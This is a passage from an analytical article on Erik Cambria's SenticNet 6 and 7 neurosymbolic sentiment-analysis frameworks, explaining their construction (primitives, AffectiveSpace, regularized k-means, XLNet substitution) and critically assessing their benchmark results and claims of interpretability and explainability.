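# Erik Cambria's SenticNet 6 and 7 as neurosymbolic frameworks for explainable AI

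## Cambria's case for joining symbolic knowledge to neural networks

SenticNet is a knowledge base for sentiment analysis, the use of computers to extract opinions and feelings from text. Its entries, called concepts, are words and short expressions such as "buy phone", each with a positive or negative polarity. Erik Cambria, a computer scientist at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore, has led the work on it since about 2010. He also uses it to argue that language systems become interpretable and trustworthy when their builders join neural networks to explicit knowledge that a person can read, a combination known as neurosymbolic AI. His group made the case for this approach mainly through SenticNet 6 (2020) and SenticNet 7 (2022).

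Cambria earned his PhD through a joint programme of the University of Stirling and the MIT Media Lab, then worked at Microsoft Research Asia and HP Labs India before joining NTU, according to the biography for his 2022 talk *Neurosymbolic AI for Sentiment Analysis*. He is now Professor of Artificial Intelligence there. He also founded a company, also called SenticNet, that sells sentiment analysis to businesses, and MIT Media Lab's *Erik Cambria Seminar* (2025) lists a second, finaXai, which offers explainable financial insights. The licence for PyPI's *Sentic*, the Python software for querying the knowledge base, allows commercial use only with a membership or written permission. Cambria therefore has a commercial as well as a scientific interest in the method, which is relevant when reading his group's comparisons with rival lexicons.

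### What both systems build on

In an interview with OpenGov Asia, Cambria gave the example of "This phone is expensive but nice" and "This phone is nice but expensive." The sentences contain the same words, but the first is praise and the second is a complaint. A common tool for analyzing such sentences is a sentiment lexicon, a list of words or expressions with a polarity for each. A lexicon would list "nice" as positive and "expensive" as negative, but getting both sentences right would also require a rule about "but".

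A lexicon is a small piece of symbolic AI, which works with explicit symbols and rules. If a program stores "beer" and "drink" as two points joined by a link labelled "is a", anyone can read the link and correct it. The papers use "subsymbolic AI" for systems that learn numerical patterns from data. For example, training a neural network on thousands of film reviews marked positive or negative adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs match the marks. The network may then classify new reviews well, but no single number corresponds to a fact about films that a person could look up.

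SenticNet's source material came from ConceptNet, a network of everyday facts that grew out of the Open Mind Common Sense project at the MIT Media Lab. According to OpenGov Asia, volunteers on the web answered questions such as what a bed is for, and the project kept only answers that several people had given. Cambria picked out the concepts that people feel positively or negatively about and built SenticNet around those.

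AffectiveSpace arranges the concepts by feeling. It is a vector space in which each concept is a list of 100 numbers that give it a direction from a central point. In *Ten Years of Sentic Computing*, Susanto, Cambria and colleagues (2021) describe how the group built it from a large table with one row per concept and one column per feature, such as "is a pet" or "causes joy". For causing joy, "win lottery" scores 0.991 and "rotten fish" scores 0. They then compressed the table into far fewer columns while roughly preserving the distances between rows. They compare concepts in the resulting space by the angle between them. "Read book" and "receive degree" point almost the same way, and "depression" points nearly the opposite way.

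The group converts a position in that space into a polarity using the Hourglass of Emotions, its own model of 24 emotions on four dimensions: joy against sadness, calmness against anger, pleasantness against disgust, and eagerness against fear. Each dimension has six levels. The joy dimension, for example, runs from ecstasy through joy and contentment to melancholy, sadness and grief. Emotions also combine across dimensions (love is joy plus pleasantness). A concept close to "disgust" gets that label and therefore a negative polarity. *Hourglass Model Revisited* (2020) presents the current version as a practical tool for sentiment analysis rather than as the ultimate model of emotion. Researchers still dispute, for instance, whether surprise is an emotion.

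The remaining ingredient is an old idea about meaning. In the early 1970s the AI researcher Roger Schank proposed, in his conceptual dependency theory, that meanings decompose into a small stock of primitives. Cambria, Li and colleagues (2020), in *SenticNet 6*, give this example of their own:

BUY(x) = GET(x) ∧ GIVE($)

In SenticNet, a primitive is a general term that stands for a group of similar concepts. INCREASE, for example, stands for grow, enlarge and intensify. SenticNet defines primitives in terms of superprimitives, which are basic states and actions such as HAVE. Getting something means going from not having it to having it, and buying something means getting it and giving money.

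The first version of SenticNet, in 2010, gave polarities to about 6,000 concepts. The number grew to about 100,000 by version 5 in 2018, according to *SenticNet* in the documentation for sentibank, a collection of sentiment lexicons. Version 6 doubled the count to 200,000 in 2020, and version 7 reached 300,000 in 2022.

### The argument

A machine that learns only from examples turns items into numbers and measures the distances between them. It may find that apples resemble oranges, which helps to group them, but Cambria and colleagues object that this leaves out what an apple is, what people use it for, where they find it and how it tastes. People learn some of that from their own experience and some from parents and teachers. Cambria calls this top-down learning and thinks machines need a counterpart to it.

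This gap can cause errors in sentiment analysis. A classifier that counts words will tend to mark "diminish suffering" as negative, because "suffering" mostly appears in negative text. Translating the phrase into primitives gives DECREASE(PAIN), which is positive. But the example is stronger evidence against word counting than against neural networks in general. BERT, a language model that represents each word based on the words around it, already existed, and Cambria's group used it to build SenticNet 6.

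Neural networks are also opaque, because a trained network outputs a label without any account of how it got there. *Seven Pillars for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Cambria, Mao and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the danger with a network that selects job candidates. The network may give weight to gender simply because most of the successful candidates in its training data were men, and nobody can look inside it to find out.

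Hand-written rules don't have this problem, but Cambria says researchers gave them up because of the labour they required. Theories like Schank's needed a comprehensive set of rules, and people had to write every one. Neural networks don't require this work, which is a large part of why researchers adopted them instead.

Cambria uses neural networks to find the symbols and logic to reason with them. In SenticNet 6, a network trained on ordinary text groups "shop for iPhone 11" and "buy Huawei Mate" under BUY(PHONE), and people write the definitions that lead from BUY to the more basic HAVE. This leaves few judgements about polarity to make. "Grow profit" and "enhance reward" both reduce to INCREASE(GAIN), so one judgement covers them and many other expressions for an increase in something good.

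Cambria and colleagues acknowledged that language as a whole might require infinitely many primitives. They thought sentiment was manageable because every meaning there has to lead to one of a finite set of emotions. For that purpose, it is enough to know which feelings a concept evokes, without knowing what the concept is. This restriction is sensible, but it fits poorly with their opening complaint that machine learning misses what an apple is, because their knowledge base is designed chiefly to record how people feel about things like apples.

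A related difficulty is the symbol grounding problem, the question of how symbols get their meaning. Someone who looks up a word in a dictionary of a language they don't know finds only more words they don't know. A chain from BUY to GET to HAVE is somewhat similar, because each symbol leads only to another symbol. Cambria's group conceded in 2020 that SenticNet does not solve the problem, and claimed only to reduce it.

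By 2023 Cambria and colleagues were making the same objection to large language models. They borrow a definition from the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who treat meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) that each match an expression e with what a speaker intends by it, i. To understand is to recover i from e. A language model trains only on expressions, so on this view it cannot learn meaning from them, however apt its answers. If that is right, the objection also applies to the neural half of SenticNet, which learns its groupings from text too. Any grounding SenticNet has must then come from the crowdsourced facts, emotion labels and written definitions that people supplied.

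### Keeping the symbols in the open

Other researchers had combined logic with neural networks before 2020. According to Cambria and colleagues, most of these systems turn symbolic logic into vectors that a network can process. "We do the opposite," they wrote, explaining that they begin with patterns in text and end with entries in a knowledge base.

The direction matters for anyone who wants to check the result. Engineers can train a network to follow the rule that killing is negative by adding a penalty for every output that breaks it. The trained network may well follow the rule, but the rule then exists only as an influence on the network's weights, where users can't read it. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) argues that explicit symbols keep the reasoning accessible when the system produces an answer, so users can trace a prediction to the symbols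 behind it and correct mistakes. The paper adds two conditions, that the symbolic reasoning stays within bounded complexity and that symbols have the same meaning in the neural and symbolic parts.

SenticNet meets the complexity condition fairly easily, since its chains of definitions are short. Agreement between the neural and symbolic parts is harder to secure. If the network assigns a word to the wrong primitive, the user will see a clear derivation that starts from an error. The user can at least see that error and correct the entry, which a purely neural classifier does not allow, but still cannot see why the network chose that primitive.

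Cambria also accepts injecting knowledge into a neural network in the form of vectors. In 2023 he and his colleagues listed this as one legitimate way to build neurosymbolic AI, alongside SenticNet 7. An earlier system from the group, Sentic LSTM, used this method to feed AffectiveSpace vectors into a network.

### From understanding language to explaining outputs

In 2020, the main promise of joining symbolic knowledge to neural networks was better language understanding. The abstract of the SenticNet 6 paper covers what deep learning lacks for language, such as cultural awareness and commonsense knowledge, and does not mention explanation. The body briefly mentions black boxes as a drawback of subsymbolic methods. The paper closes with Noam Chomsky's view that science does not make discoveries by running statistics over huge amounts of data. In NTU's *Unlocking language for machines* (2021),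 Cambria likewise presented combining symbolic and subsymbolic AI as a step from processing language towards understanding it.

Two years later, Cambria, Liu and colleagues (2022) put "explainable" in the title of *SenticNet 7*. They name five key problems with AI: dependency, reproducibility, trustworthiness, interpretability and explainability. They also criticise the field more sharply than before, writing that most AI research has sunk to mimicking intelligent behaviour and should be called "pareidoliac" intelligence, after pareidolia, the habit of seeing faces in clouds.

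The list has a history. In the interview with OpenGov Asia, which dates from the time of SenticNet 5, Cambria had named three problems, and Susanto and colleagues repeated them in 2021:

- Dependency: machine learning needs a lot of training data and depends on the domain that the data came from.
- Consistency: a change in the training or the settings leads to different results.
- Transparency: nobody can follow the reasoning.

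Reproducibility seems to be consistency renamed, and interpretability and explainability seem to be transparency split in two. Only trustworthiness is new. Cambria and colleagues define the five properties they claim for SenticNet 7, but do not individually define the five problems.

The concern about opacity was present from the start, but its role in the argument changed, so the argument now needs different evidence. A benchmark can show whether a system classifies text more accurately, but not whether its explanations are good.

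### The seven pillars and after

The 2023 article is the fullest statement of what Cambria wants from AI in general. Cambria and colleagues call it a manifesto and organise it under seven "pillars". Under multidisciplinarity, they ask for more linguistics, psychology and ethics in a field that relies heavily on mathematics. Task decomposition means solving the parts of a problem separately, and they count 15 parts in sentiment analysis alone, from standardising informal spelling to interpreting metaphor. Parallel analogy means keeping several representations of the same data, so that a system can switch when one fails. Symbol grounding is the central pillar, under which they recommend neurosymbolic AI for combining the strengths of symbolic and neural methods. Under similarity measure, they ask for better ways of comparing vectors than plain distance, and under intention awareness, for systems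 that take account of what their users believe and want.

The last pillar, trustworthiness, bears most directly on SenticNet. In 2022 the group had called its outputs trustworthy because each came with a confidence score. A year later Cambria and colleagues warned that such a score is pointless if the calculation uses the wrong parameters. They also wanted researchers to judge explanations separately on plausibility, meaning whether people find the explanation acceptable, and faithfulness, meaning whether it reflects how the model reached its decision. This standard is stricter than the definitions in the SenticNet 7 paper. The article ends by calling for regular audits and enforceable regulation, and by comparing AI to plastic, a useful invention that came to threaten its inventors.

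Cambria has kept to this programme since. The abstract for his June 2025 seminar at the MIT Media Lab repeats, almost word for word, the 2023 list of tasks that are hard for AI, including sarcasm and narrative understanding, although language models had improved greatly in between. The same year he co-edited a special issue of *IEEE Intelligent Systems* on affective computing, the study of systems that recognise and respond to human emotion. Its introduction, *Explicable Artificial Intelligence for Affective Computing* (Mao, Cambria and colleagues, 2025), follows the seven pillars and extends "explicability" well beyond transparent algorithms to include ethics and the humanities. The six articles it introduces cover topics ranging from depression detection to hate speech moderation and driving behaviour.

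His technical work has taken the same approach. *CEREBRAL*, by Kushwaha, Cambria and Hussain, extends the neurosymbolic approach to multimodal emotion recognition, using a logic program for inference and the Hourglass as a source of constraints. SenticNet has reached version 9, which Cambria and five co-authors published in 2026. Its subtitle still includes "conceptual primitive discovery", now alongside "generative commonsense".

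## SenticNet 6 (2020): how it was built and how well it did

In *SenticNet 5*, Cambria, Poria and colleagues (2018) had already trained a neural network to group similar expressions under primitives. SenticNet 6 kept most of that design but added BERT to the search for similar expressions, put a layer of superprimitives beneath the primitives, and doubled the number of concepts.

### Finding words that can replace each other

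The group first collects expressions that mean roughly the same thing. It treats this as lexical substitution, the task of finding words that can replace a given word in a sentence without changing the sentence's meaning. It starts from the verb-noun and adjective-noun pairs in ConceptNet, with an example sentence for each. One word of the pair is the target, and the rest of the sentence is its context.

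For instance, the target in "When idle, Dave enjoys eating cake with his sister" is "eat". The 2018 network's top substitutes were "dine", "consume", "gulp", "chew" and "ingest". A simpler method, which averages the vectors of the surrounding words, produced "drink", which is close to "eat" but doesn't go with cake.

Cambria and colleagues describe two networks for this job in SenticNet 6. One is a biLSTM (bidirectional long short-term memory network), which processes text word by word in both directions and carries forward a summary of the words so far. It produces one vector for the words to the left of the target and another for the words to the right, and a further layer merges the two into a single context vector. Training pushes that vector towards the word that appeared in the gap and away from ten words drawn at random. The other network is BERT, which the group first trained further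 on ukWaC, a web corpus of about two billion words. It takes the sentence without the target and also outputs a context vector. The paper does not explain how the two networks work together in the finished system.

Every candidate word then gets a score. If c is the vector of the target word, v that of the context and b that of the candidate, the score is:

score(b) = cos(b, c) · cos(b, v) · cos(BERT(v, b), BERT(v, c))

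The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The first factor compares the candidate with the original word, and the second compares it with the context. The third is the cosine between BERT's two outputs for the whole sentence, one with the candidate in place and one with the original word. Version 5 used only the first two factors.

The paper also gives a version that adds the three cosines, but the group ranks candidates by the product because it is stricter. In an invented example, one candidate has cosines of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and another has 0.6 for all three. Addition puts the first candidate ahead, by 1.9 to 1.8, but multiplication puts the second ahead, by 0.216 to 0.081. A word that resembles the target and suits the context therefore ranks low if it changes the meaning of the sentence.

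Each substitute yields a new concept. Replacing "buy" with "purchase" turns "buy phone" into "purchase phone", so the lexicon can grow without anyone writing the entries.

### Naming and defining the clusters

The substitutes form clusters, and each cluster takes the name of the member that occurs most often in ordinary text, as with INCREASE. Nouns are grouped the same way, so pasta, cheesecake and steak fall under FOOD, and both "offer noodles for sale" and "vend ice cream" become SELL(FOOD). In version 5, the group put each concept in only one cluster and discarded members whose polarity clashed with the majority. This keeps each cluster consistent, but it allows a word with two senses to keep only one.

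People write the definitions that come next. In BUY(x) = GET(x) ∧ GIVE($), the symbol ∧ means "and". GET has its own definition, in which the exclamation mark means "not":

GET(x): !HAVE(x) → HAVE(x)

The superprimitive HAVE is defined as the existence of an object where the subject is. SELL(x) means bartering x for money. Bartering means giving one thing and getting another, so SELL(x) is defined as GIVE(x) ∧ GET($). Definitions like these describe events without classifying them as good or bad.

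For verbs that do have a polarity, the group instead writes the verb as a transition between opposite states. INCREASE, for example, goes from LESS to MORE. In 2018 Cambria and colleagues used the state INTACT to show how one judgement can settle the polarity of several words. Once INTACT is labelled positive, FIX is positive because it restores that state, and BREAK is negative because it ends it. "Broken", "crumbled" and "shredded" are also negative because they stand for the opposite of INTACT.

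### The path from CLEAN to DIRTY

The group uses AffectiveSpace to decide which states are positive, since concepts associated with similar feelings lie close together there. For two opposite states, such as CLEAN and DIRTY, it looks for a route through relevant concepts instead of the shortest route, which would pass through many irrelevant ones.

The method is a variant of k-means, a standard way of sorting points into groups. Ordinary k-means places a fixed number of centres among the points and moves them until the points are as close as possible to their nearest centres. Regularized k-means also links the centres in a chain, with its ends fixed at CLEAN and DIRTY. It looks for the chain that minimises this cost:

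(γ/2) Σᵢ Σⱼ ‖xᵢ − wⱼ‖² δ(uᵢ, j) + (λ/2) Σⱼ ‖wⱼ₊₁ − wⱼ‖²

Here xᵢ is the position of concept i, and wⱼ is the position of centre j. The term δ(uᵢ, j) is 1 if concept i belongs to centre j and 0 if it doesn't, so the first half of the formula adds up the squared distances between concepts and their own centres. The second half does the same for neighbouring centres. Raising the weight γ relative to λ makes the chain of centres bend to follow the concepts closely, while raising λ relative to γ straightens it and leaves it farther from many of them.

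Ragusa, Gastaldo and colleagues had already drawn such paths through AffectiveSpace in *Cognitive Insights into Sentic Spaces Using Principal Paths* (2019). They used graphs to judge qualitatively whether the space was consistent with the Hourglass of Emotions. SenticNet 6 uses the paths to assign labels.

Concepts near the middle of the space are almost neutral, so the group keeps only the 20 nearest each end of the path. These include "spotless" and "immaculate" near CLEAN, and "filthy" and "soiled" near DIRTY. Of the Hourglass emotions, pleasantness is on average the closest to the 20 concepts near CLEAN, and disgust is the closest to the 20 near DIRTY. CLEAN therefore becomes positive and DIRTY negative, and every concept linked to either state inherits its emotion and polarity.

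SenticNet 6 finds the polarity of a phrase by multiplying the signs of its primitives, a rule the group had introduced with version 5. For example, "diminish suffering" becomes DECREASE(PAIN). Both primitives are negative, so the phrase is positive. INCREASE(LOSS) and DECREASE(GAIN) each combine a positive and a negative primitive, so both are negative.

### Testing the parts

The group tested the substitution method on two public datasets, from 2007 and 2014, in which people had suggested replacements for words in sentences. They measured performance by generalized average precision, which is high when a system ranks the replacements in much the same order as people do. SenticNet 6 scored 59.48% on the first dataset and 57.32% on the second. The better of two baselines, a 2015 method that uses word vectors and grammatical relations, scored 55.10% and 53.60%.

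That baseline was out of date, because *BERT-based Lexical Substitution* (Zhou, Ge and colleagues, 2019) had already reported 60.5% and 57.6%, slightly above SenticNet 6 on both datasets. SenticNet 5 had scored 58.55% and 56.25% without BERT, so version 6 added only about one point. The method is competitive, but the paper's comparison makes it look stronger against other methods than it was.

Ranking is also easier than building SenticNet 6's clusters, which requires searching all possible words. In the ranking task, as Zhou and colleagues explain, the system receives the candidates in advance. When their own system had to propose substitutes from the whole vocabulary, its first choice was correct in 51.1% of cases on the 2007 data and 56.3% on the 2014 data. The accuracy of SenticNet 6's search is unknown because nobody scored the clusters themselves.

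A separate test covered the path method, using 5,000 concepts from LiveJournal, a blogging site. Regularized k-means gave the right polarity for 91.54% of them, compared with 77.91% for ordinary k-means and 82.76% for sentic medoids, an earlier method from Cambria's group. Regularized k-means roughly halves the error rate of sentic medoids, but still gives more than 400 concepts the wrong polarity. In SenticNet, an error in a key state passes to everything linked to it. Cambria and colleagues don't say who decided the correct answers.

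### Fifteen lexicons on six datasets

The main test compared SenticNet 6 with 15 other sentiment lexicons, including SenticNet 5, on six sets of sentences. One set, SST (the Stanford Sentiment Treebank), comes from film reviews, and the other five are tweets. Cambria and colleagues used each lexicon to classify the sentences as positive or negative, applying the same two rules each time, one for negation and one for words like "but". Without these rules, they note, every lexicon would misclassify "The car is very old but rather not expensive".

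SenticNet 6 came first on every dataset, usually by a wide margin. The paper also gives the number of positive and negative sentences in each set, which provides a simple benchmark. On SemEval-2016, 13,942 of the 17,639 tweets are positive, so a program that always answered "positive" would be right 79.0% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for all six sets.

| Dataset | Positive | Negative | Always the commoner answer | Best rival lexicon | SenticNet 6 |
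|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SST | 4,871 | 4,650 | 51.2% | 55.75% | 75.43% |
| STS | 632 | 1,402 | 68.9% | 67.69% | 83.82% |
| SemEval-2013 | 5,349 | 2,186 | 71.0% | 68.17% | 81.79% |
| SemEval-2015 | 5,809 | 2,407 | 70.7% | 56.03% | 80.19% |
| SemEval-2016 | 13,942 | 3,697 | 79.0% | 70.80% | 82.23% |
| Sanders | 570 | 654 | 53.4% | 64.95% | 77.62% |

SenticNet 6's score of 82.23% on SemEval-2016 is among its highest, but it is only about three points, or roughly 560 tweets, above what a program would score by giving every tweet the same answer. Its lowest score, 75.43% on SST, is much stronger evidence for SenticNet 6, because a constant answer gets barely half of those sentences right. On four of the six datasets, every rival scored lower than a constant answer.

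These comparisons assume that the scores are accuracy, since the paper doesn't name the measure for this test. If the measure was instead an F1 score averaged equally over the two classes, giving the same answer every time would score only about 44% on SemEval-2016, and SenticNet 6's result there would be far more impressive.

The rival lexicons' scores are suspiciously low. A coin toss would get about 50%, yet WordNet-Affect, a lexicon of 4,787 words, scored 3.27% on SemEval-2015. That is hard to explain unless sentences containing none of a lexicon's words counted as errors. Cambria and his coauthors give an explanation consistent with this, attributing SenticNet 6's win mostly to its size and most of the rivals' errors to missing entries.

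So the test mainly measures coverage, meaning how often a lexicon gives any answer. Coverage matters to anyone using a lexicon, but it is different from accuracy, or how often the polarity is right when there is an entry. Scoring two lexicons only on sentences that both can handle would have separated accuracy from coverage.

A lexicon's contents clearly matter as well as its size. On SemEval-2016, ANEW, with 1,030 words, beat the NRC hashtag lexicon, with 54,128, by 42.20% to 25.28%. SenticNet 6 may owe part of its lead to better entries. The group ran no ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to see how much worse it gets, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gain over SenticNet 5 came from BERT, from the primitives, or from having twice as many concepts.

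Cambria and colleagues argue that primitives remove the need for a lexicon that gives polarities to thousands of expressions, because the polarities of the superprimitives are enough. Yet they attribute their best result to the 200,000 entries in their lexicon. These claims are in some tension, but they are compatible if the primitives are mainly an easy way to produce entries. In that case, the experiment supports the method as a useful way to build a large lexicon, but provides little evidence about whether reasoning with primitives improves the analysis of a sentence.

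The rules applied with a lexicon may matter more than its entries. In 2018, Cambria and colleagues reported 92.8% on film reviews for SenticNet 5 with "sentic patterns", which include many more rules than the two basic ones for passing polarity between parts of a sentence. In the 2020 table, SenticNet 5 gets 53.61% on SST with only the two basic rules. The 39-point gap is only a rough guide, because the two sets of sentences come largely from the same source but are not identical. Still, SentiWordNet, an older lexicon, reached 84.2% with the full patterns in 2018, well above the 75.43% SenticNet 6 reached without them.

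Cambria and his colleagues say that most of the sentences SenticNet 6 got wrong contained sarcasm or microtext, the abbreviations and informal spellings common on Twitter. They considered converting microtext to standard English first, but decided that this would have meant adding other steps too, such as sarcasm detection. The test also leaves out neutral text, which anyone monitoring real tweets would have to deal with. SemEval-2015, for example, has 15,195 tweets, but only 8,216 of them are positive or negative.

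### No neural classifier in the comparison

Cambria and colleagues say that combining symbolic and subsymbolic AI is superior to using either alone. The sentence test offers no evidence that the combination beats subsymbolic AI alone, because all 15 competitors are lexicons. Their review of earlier work mentions a neural network that reached 85% on film reviews in the 2013 paper that introduced SST.

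BERT would have been an obvious system to compare with SenticNet 6. *BERT* (2018), in which Jacob Devlin and colleagues introduced the network, reports accuracies of 93.5% for the smaller version and 94.9% for the larger one on SST-2, the two-way version of SST. The SenticNet group's test sentences differ slightly from these, but that can't explain a gap of 18 points or more. The group used BERT to find synonyms for its lexicon, but BERT could also have classified the sentences directly, and apparently more accurately.

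However, BERT needed about 67,000 labelled examples to reach those scores, while SenticNet 6 needs none for a new dataset. This was a real advantage in 2020, but it has since shrunk because large language models can also do the task without labelled examples. In a 2024 study, Krugmann and Hartmann found that models like GPT-4 can match or beat specialised sentiment classifiers this way, although the models had some trouble with very short or informal texts (cited in Schmitt, Schwerk and Lempert, 2026, *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models*).

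A neural classifier's higher accuracy would not refute the argument for readable symbols, because users might accept some loss of accuracy for a result they can check. But Cambria and colleagues did not test the part of SenticNet 6 that people are supposed to read. They write that the definitions of primitives in terms of superprimitives need no evaluation because they are manual. Hand-written definitions can be wrong or incomplete, and two people may define the same primitive differently. The group could have asked several people to write definitions independently and measured how often they agreed. The paper uses the term symbolic evaluation for its LiveJournal test of regularized k-means, a numerical method that works on distances between vectors.

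## SenticNet 7 (2022): the framework and its claim to be explainable

SenticNet 7 keeps the main design of version 6, in which a neural network groups words under primitives and definitions lead from those primitives to a few basic ones. Cambria and colleagues changed the network, added a step that separates words by feeling, and arranged the primitives in levels. They also claimed that the system works in a "completely interpretable and explainable manner".

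The new network is XLNet, a language model that Yang and colleagues introduced in 2019. BERT learns by predicting a few hidden words in each sentence, whereas XLNet learns to predict all the words, in random order. Given "she accepts the offer", it might predict "accepts" from "offer" in one round of training, and "offer" from "she" and "accepts" in another. Cambria and colleagues expected this to capture the relations between words better. The search for substitutes is otherwise almost the same, with XLNet replacing BERT in the product of three cosines. For ACCEPT, the search aims to find words like "welcome", "agree" and "embrace".

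### Separating "accept" from "reject"

The search also tends to find "reject". People both accept and reject jobs and offers, so the two verbs appear in much the same sentences. A network that learns from context will place them close together, which is a serious problem for a system that has to tell positive from negative.

The group's solution uses ConceptNet as a graph, in which concepts are points and the facts that connect them are links. It scores how similar two concepts are in feeling, based on their links to the 24 emotions of the Hourglass model. The score combines six standard measures of similarity between points in a graph:

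- Common neighbours counts the points that have links to both concepts.
- Jaccard divides that count by the number of points with a link to either concept.
- Adamic–Adar also counts shared neighbours, but gives less weight to those with many links of their own.
- Preferential attachment multiplies the two concepts' numbers of neighbours.
- Katz adds up all the paths between the two concepts, counting longer paths less.
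- The last measure, from Leicht and colleagues (2006), adds a term to Katz for a point's similarity to itself. As the paper prints the formulas, the two have the same form for any pair of different concepts.

These measures have different scales, so the group rescales each one to run from 0 to 1 and then takes a weighted sum. For concepts u and v, the score is:

S(u, v) = Σₖ φₖ · (sₖ(u, v) − min sₖ) / (max sₖ − min sₖ)

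Here sₖ is one of the measures, φₖ is its weight, and the minimum and maximum are over all pairs in the graph.

Suppose there were only two measures: common neighbours, which runs from 0 to 10 across the graph and has a weight of 0.4, and Jaccard, which runs from 0 to 1 and has a weight of 0.6. If "accept" and "welcome" share 6 of their 8 combined neighbours, the rescaled values are 0.6 and 0.75, and the score is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.69. If "accept" and "reject" share only 2 of 20, the values are 0.2 and 0.1, and the score is 0.14. "Welcome" therefore stays in the same group as "accept", while "reject" goes into a different one. Without the rescaling, the count of 6 would far outweigh the Jaccard value, which can never exceed 1.

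The group sets the weights with quantum-behaved particle swarm optimization, a random search that moves many candidate sets of weights towards the ones that have predicted links best so far.

This step depends heavily on which links the graph contains. ConceptNet links some words to their opposites, so predicting its links well in general would not separate "accept" from "reject". The six formulas also treat all neighbours alike, whether or not they are emotions. Two concepts with many common neighbours evoke the same feelings if the graph contains only links to emotions, but if it contains all of ConceptNet's links for "accept" and "reject", the two verbs could easily get a high score.

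### Opposites and the paths between them

The group then pairs each primitive with its opposite, such as SUPPORT with OBSTRUCT and FRIEND with ENEMY. As in version 6, one combination of primitives covers many phrases. "Help buddy", "assist pal" and "stand up for homeboy" all become SUPPORT(FRIEND), which is positive.

Cambria and colleagues present this as a way to account for context without a black box. It also keeps the lexicon manageable. If each of those four primitives covered 50 expressions, 200 entries would cover 10,000 verb-noun combinations.

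Finally, the group studies the path between each pair of opposites, as it had done for CLEAN and DIRTY in version 6, and uses these "sentic paths" to refine the clusters further. The paths also provide the confidence score, from 0 to 100%, that accompanies each positive or negative label.

### From "murdered" to a negative label

The paper's main example is the sentence "Roberta murdered Elmo". The system matches "murdered" to the primitive MURDER and then follows a chain of definitions.

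| Level | Primitive | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | MURDER | KILL(PERSON) |
| 2 | KILL | DEACTIVATE(LIFE) |
| 1 | DEACTIVATE | TERMINATE(PROCESS) |
| 0 | TERMINATE(x) | x goes from existing to not existing |

With the names filled in, the sentence becomes "Roberta TERMINATE(Elmo.LIFE.PROCESS)", meaning that Roberta ended the process of Elmo's life. Cambria and colleagues call this kind of sentence a protolanguage. They associate the end of Elmo's life with fear and anger towards Roberta, who caused it, and sadness towards Elmo. All three emotions are negative in the Hourglass model, so both Roberta and Elmo get a negative label.

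To save time, the system stores the result of this derivation, MURDER := NEGATIVE, instead of repeating the steps each time. It can show the steps on request.

Most statistical classifiers would also label the sentence negative, as Cambria and colleagues acknowledge, because "murdered" usually appears in negative sentences. The example therefore shows a difference in reasons, not accuracy. The reasons usefully distinguish how people feel about the murderer from how they feel about the victim, which a single label for the sentence does not, but the last step discards this distinction by marking both as negative. A company that tracks opinions about its brand would want to keep the distinction, since sympathy for the brand and anger at it call for different responses.

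The emotions must also depend on what ends. Fear and sadness fit the end of a life, but relief fits the end of a headache, and both are cases of TERMINATE. An explanation of the feeling therefore has to include LIFE as well as TERMINATE, the bottom of the chain.

### Accuracy against other lexicons

The group compared SenticNet 7 with 20 other sentiment lexicons on 10 datasets. According to sentibank, SenticNet 7 was the most accurate, with scores from 77.04% to 90.08%. The task was again to choose between positive and negative, without neutral text. Where possible, the group classified sentences using each lexicon's own method, which is fairer than the 2020 test, where the same two rules were used for all of them.

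Version 6 scored between 75.43% and 83.82%, but it was tested on six datasets instead of ten, so comparing the two ranges doesn't show how much the system improved. Version 7 also has 50% more entries than version 6, which further complicates the comparison. As in 2020, outperforming other lexicons doesn't show that the system outperforms a neural classifier.

The comparison with 20 lexicons also does not show that the system's explanations are good. *Emotions in the Loop* (2025), a survey of computer systems for emotional support, obscures this by mentioning the comparison and then crediting Cambria's group with showing that its method overcame the problems of trustworthiness, interpretability and explainability. The claims about explanation need separate evidence, and assessing them starts with establishing what the group means by them.

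### Unsupervised and reproducible

Cambria and colleagues call the framework unsupervised because it needs no training on labelled data and isn't tied to any domain. XLNet learns from ordinary text, but people still supply much of the knowledge, including the facts in ConceptNet and, in version 6, the definitions of the primitives. In *SenticNet 8*, Cambria, Zhang and colleagues (2024) still list defining primitives by hand as a limitation, so version 7 presumably relied on it too. They defend the practice by arguing that people need to define each primitive only once, because its meaning doesn't change over time.

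The claim about domains is harder to accept. "Unpredictable" is praise for the plot of a film and a complaint about the steering of a car. A method may run unchanged on both kinds of review and still get one of them wrong. Cambria had worked on adapting sentiment lexicons to particular domains in a 2019 paper with Xing and Pallucchini, which the SenticNet 7 paper cites. *Sentic Computing*, an overview on the SenticNet group's website, repeats the definitions of the other four properties almost word for word but leaves out "unsupervised".

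The group uses "reproducible" to mean that each reasoning step can be recorded and repeated. The chain from MURDER to TERMINATE meets this standard, since anyone who follows the same definitions will reach the same result. The recorded steps distinguish SenticNet from a neural classifier with fixed weights, which also normally gives the same sentence the same label every time.

The definition doesn't cover how the group built the knowledge base. The search for the six weights starts from random numbers, so a second run could settle on different weights and put some words in different clusters. Training XLNet further also involves chance. This doesn't affect anyone who downloads the finished knowledge base, but a researcher who rebuilds it may get a somewhat different SenticNet, which is close to the inconsistency the group itself criticizes in machine learning.

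### Interpretable

Cambria and colleagues call SenticNet 7 interpretable because, they say, the process that takes words to their primitives is "fully transparent". The result of that process is easy to read. A user can see that "murdered" belongs to MURDER and can disagree. But XLNet did the grouping, using millions of numbers that no one can read as reasons. The most readable part of the system is the chain of definitions that comes after the grouping, which Cambria and colleagues don't mention when they define "interpretable".

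How much this matters depends on what counts as an interpretable model. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin distinguished models that are interpretable by design from black boxes explained afterwards. She argued that people should use the interpretable kind for high-stakes decisions. An explanation added later cannot match the original model in every case, because if it did, it could replace the model. If it matches in 90% of cases, users cannot tell whether their own case is among the other 10%.

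Cambria and colleagues cite several attempts to make neural sentiment classifiers more explainable. Bodria and colleagues (2020), for example, examined a network's attention weights, which are numbers for how much weight the network gives each word. Such weights may highlight "murdered" without showing how the network got from that word to its answer. (Version 8 of SenticNet itself uses attention weights to pick out important words.)

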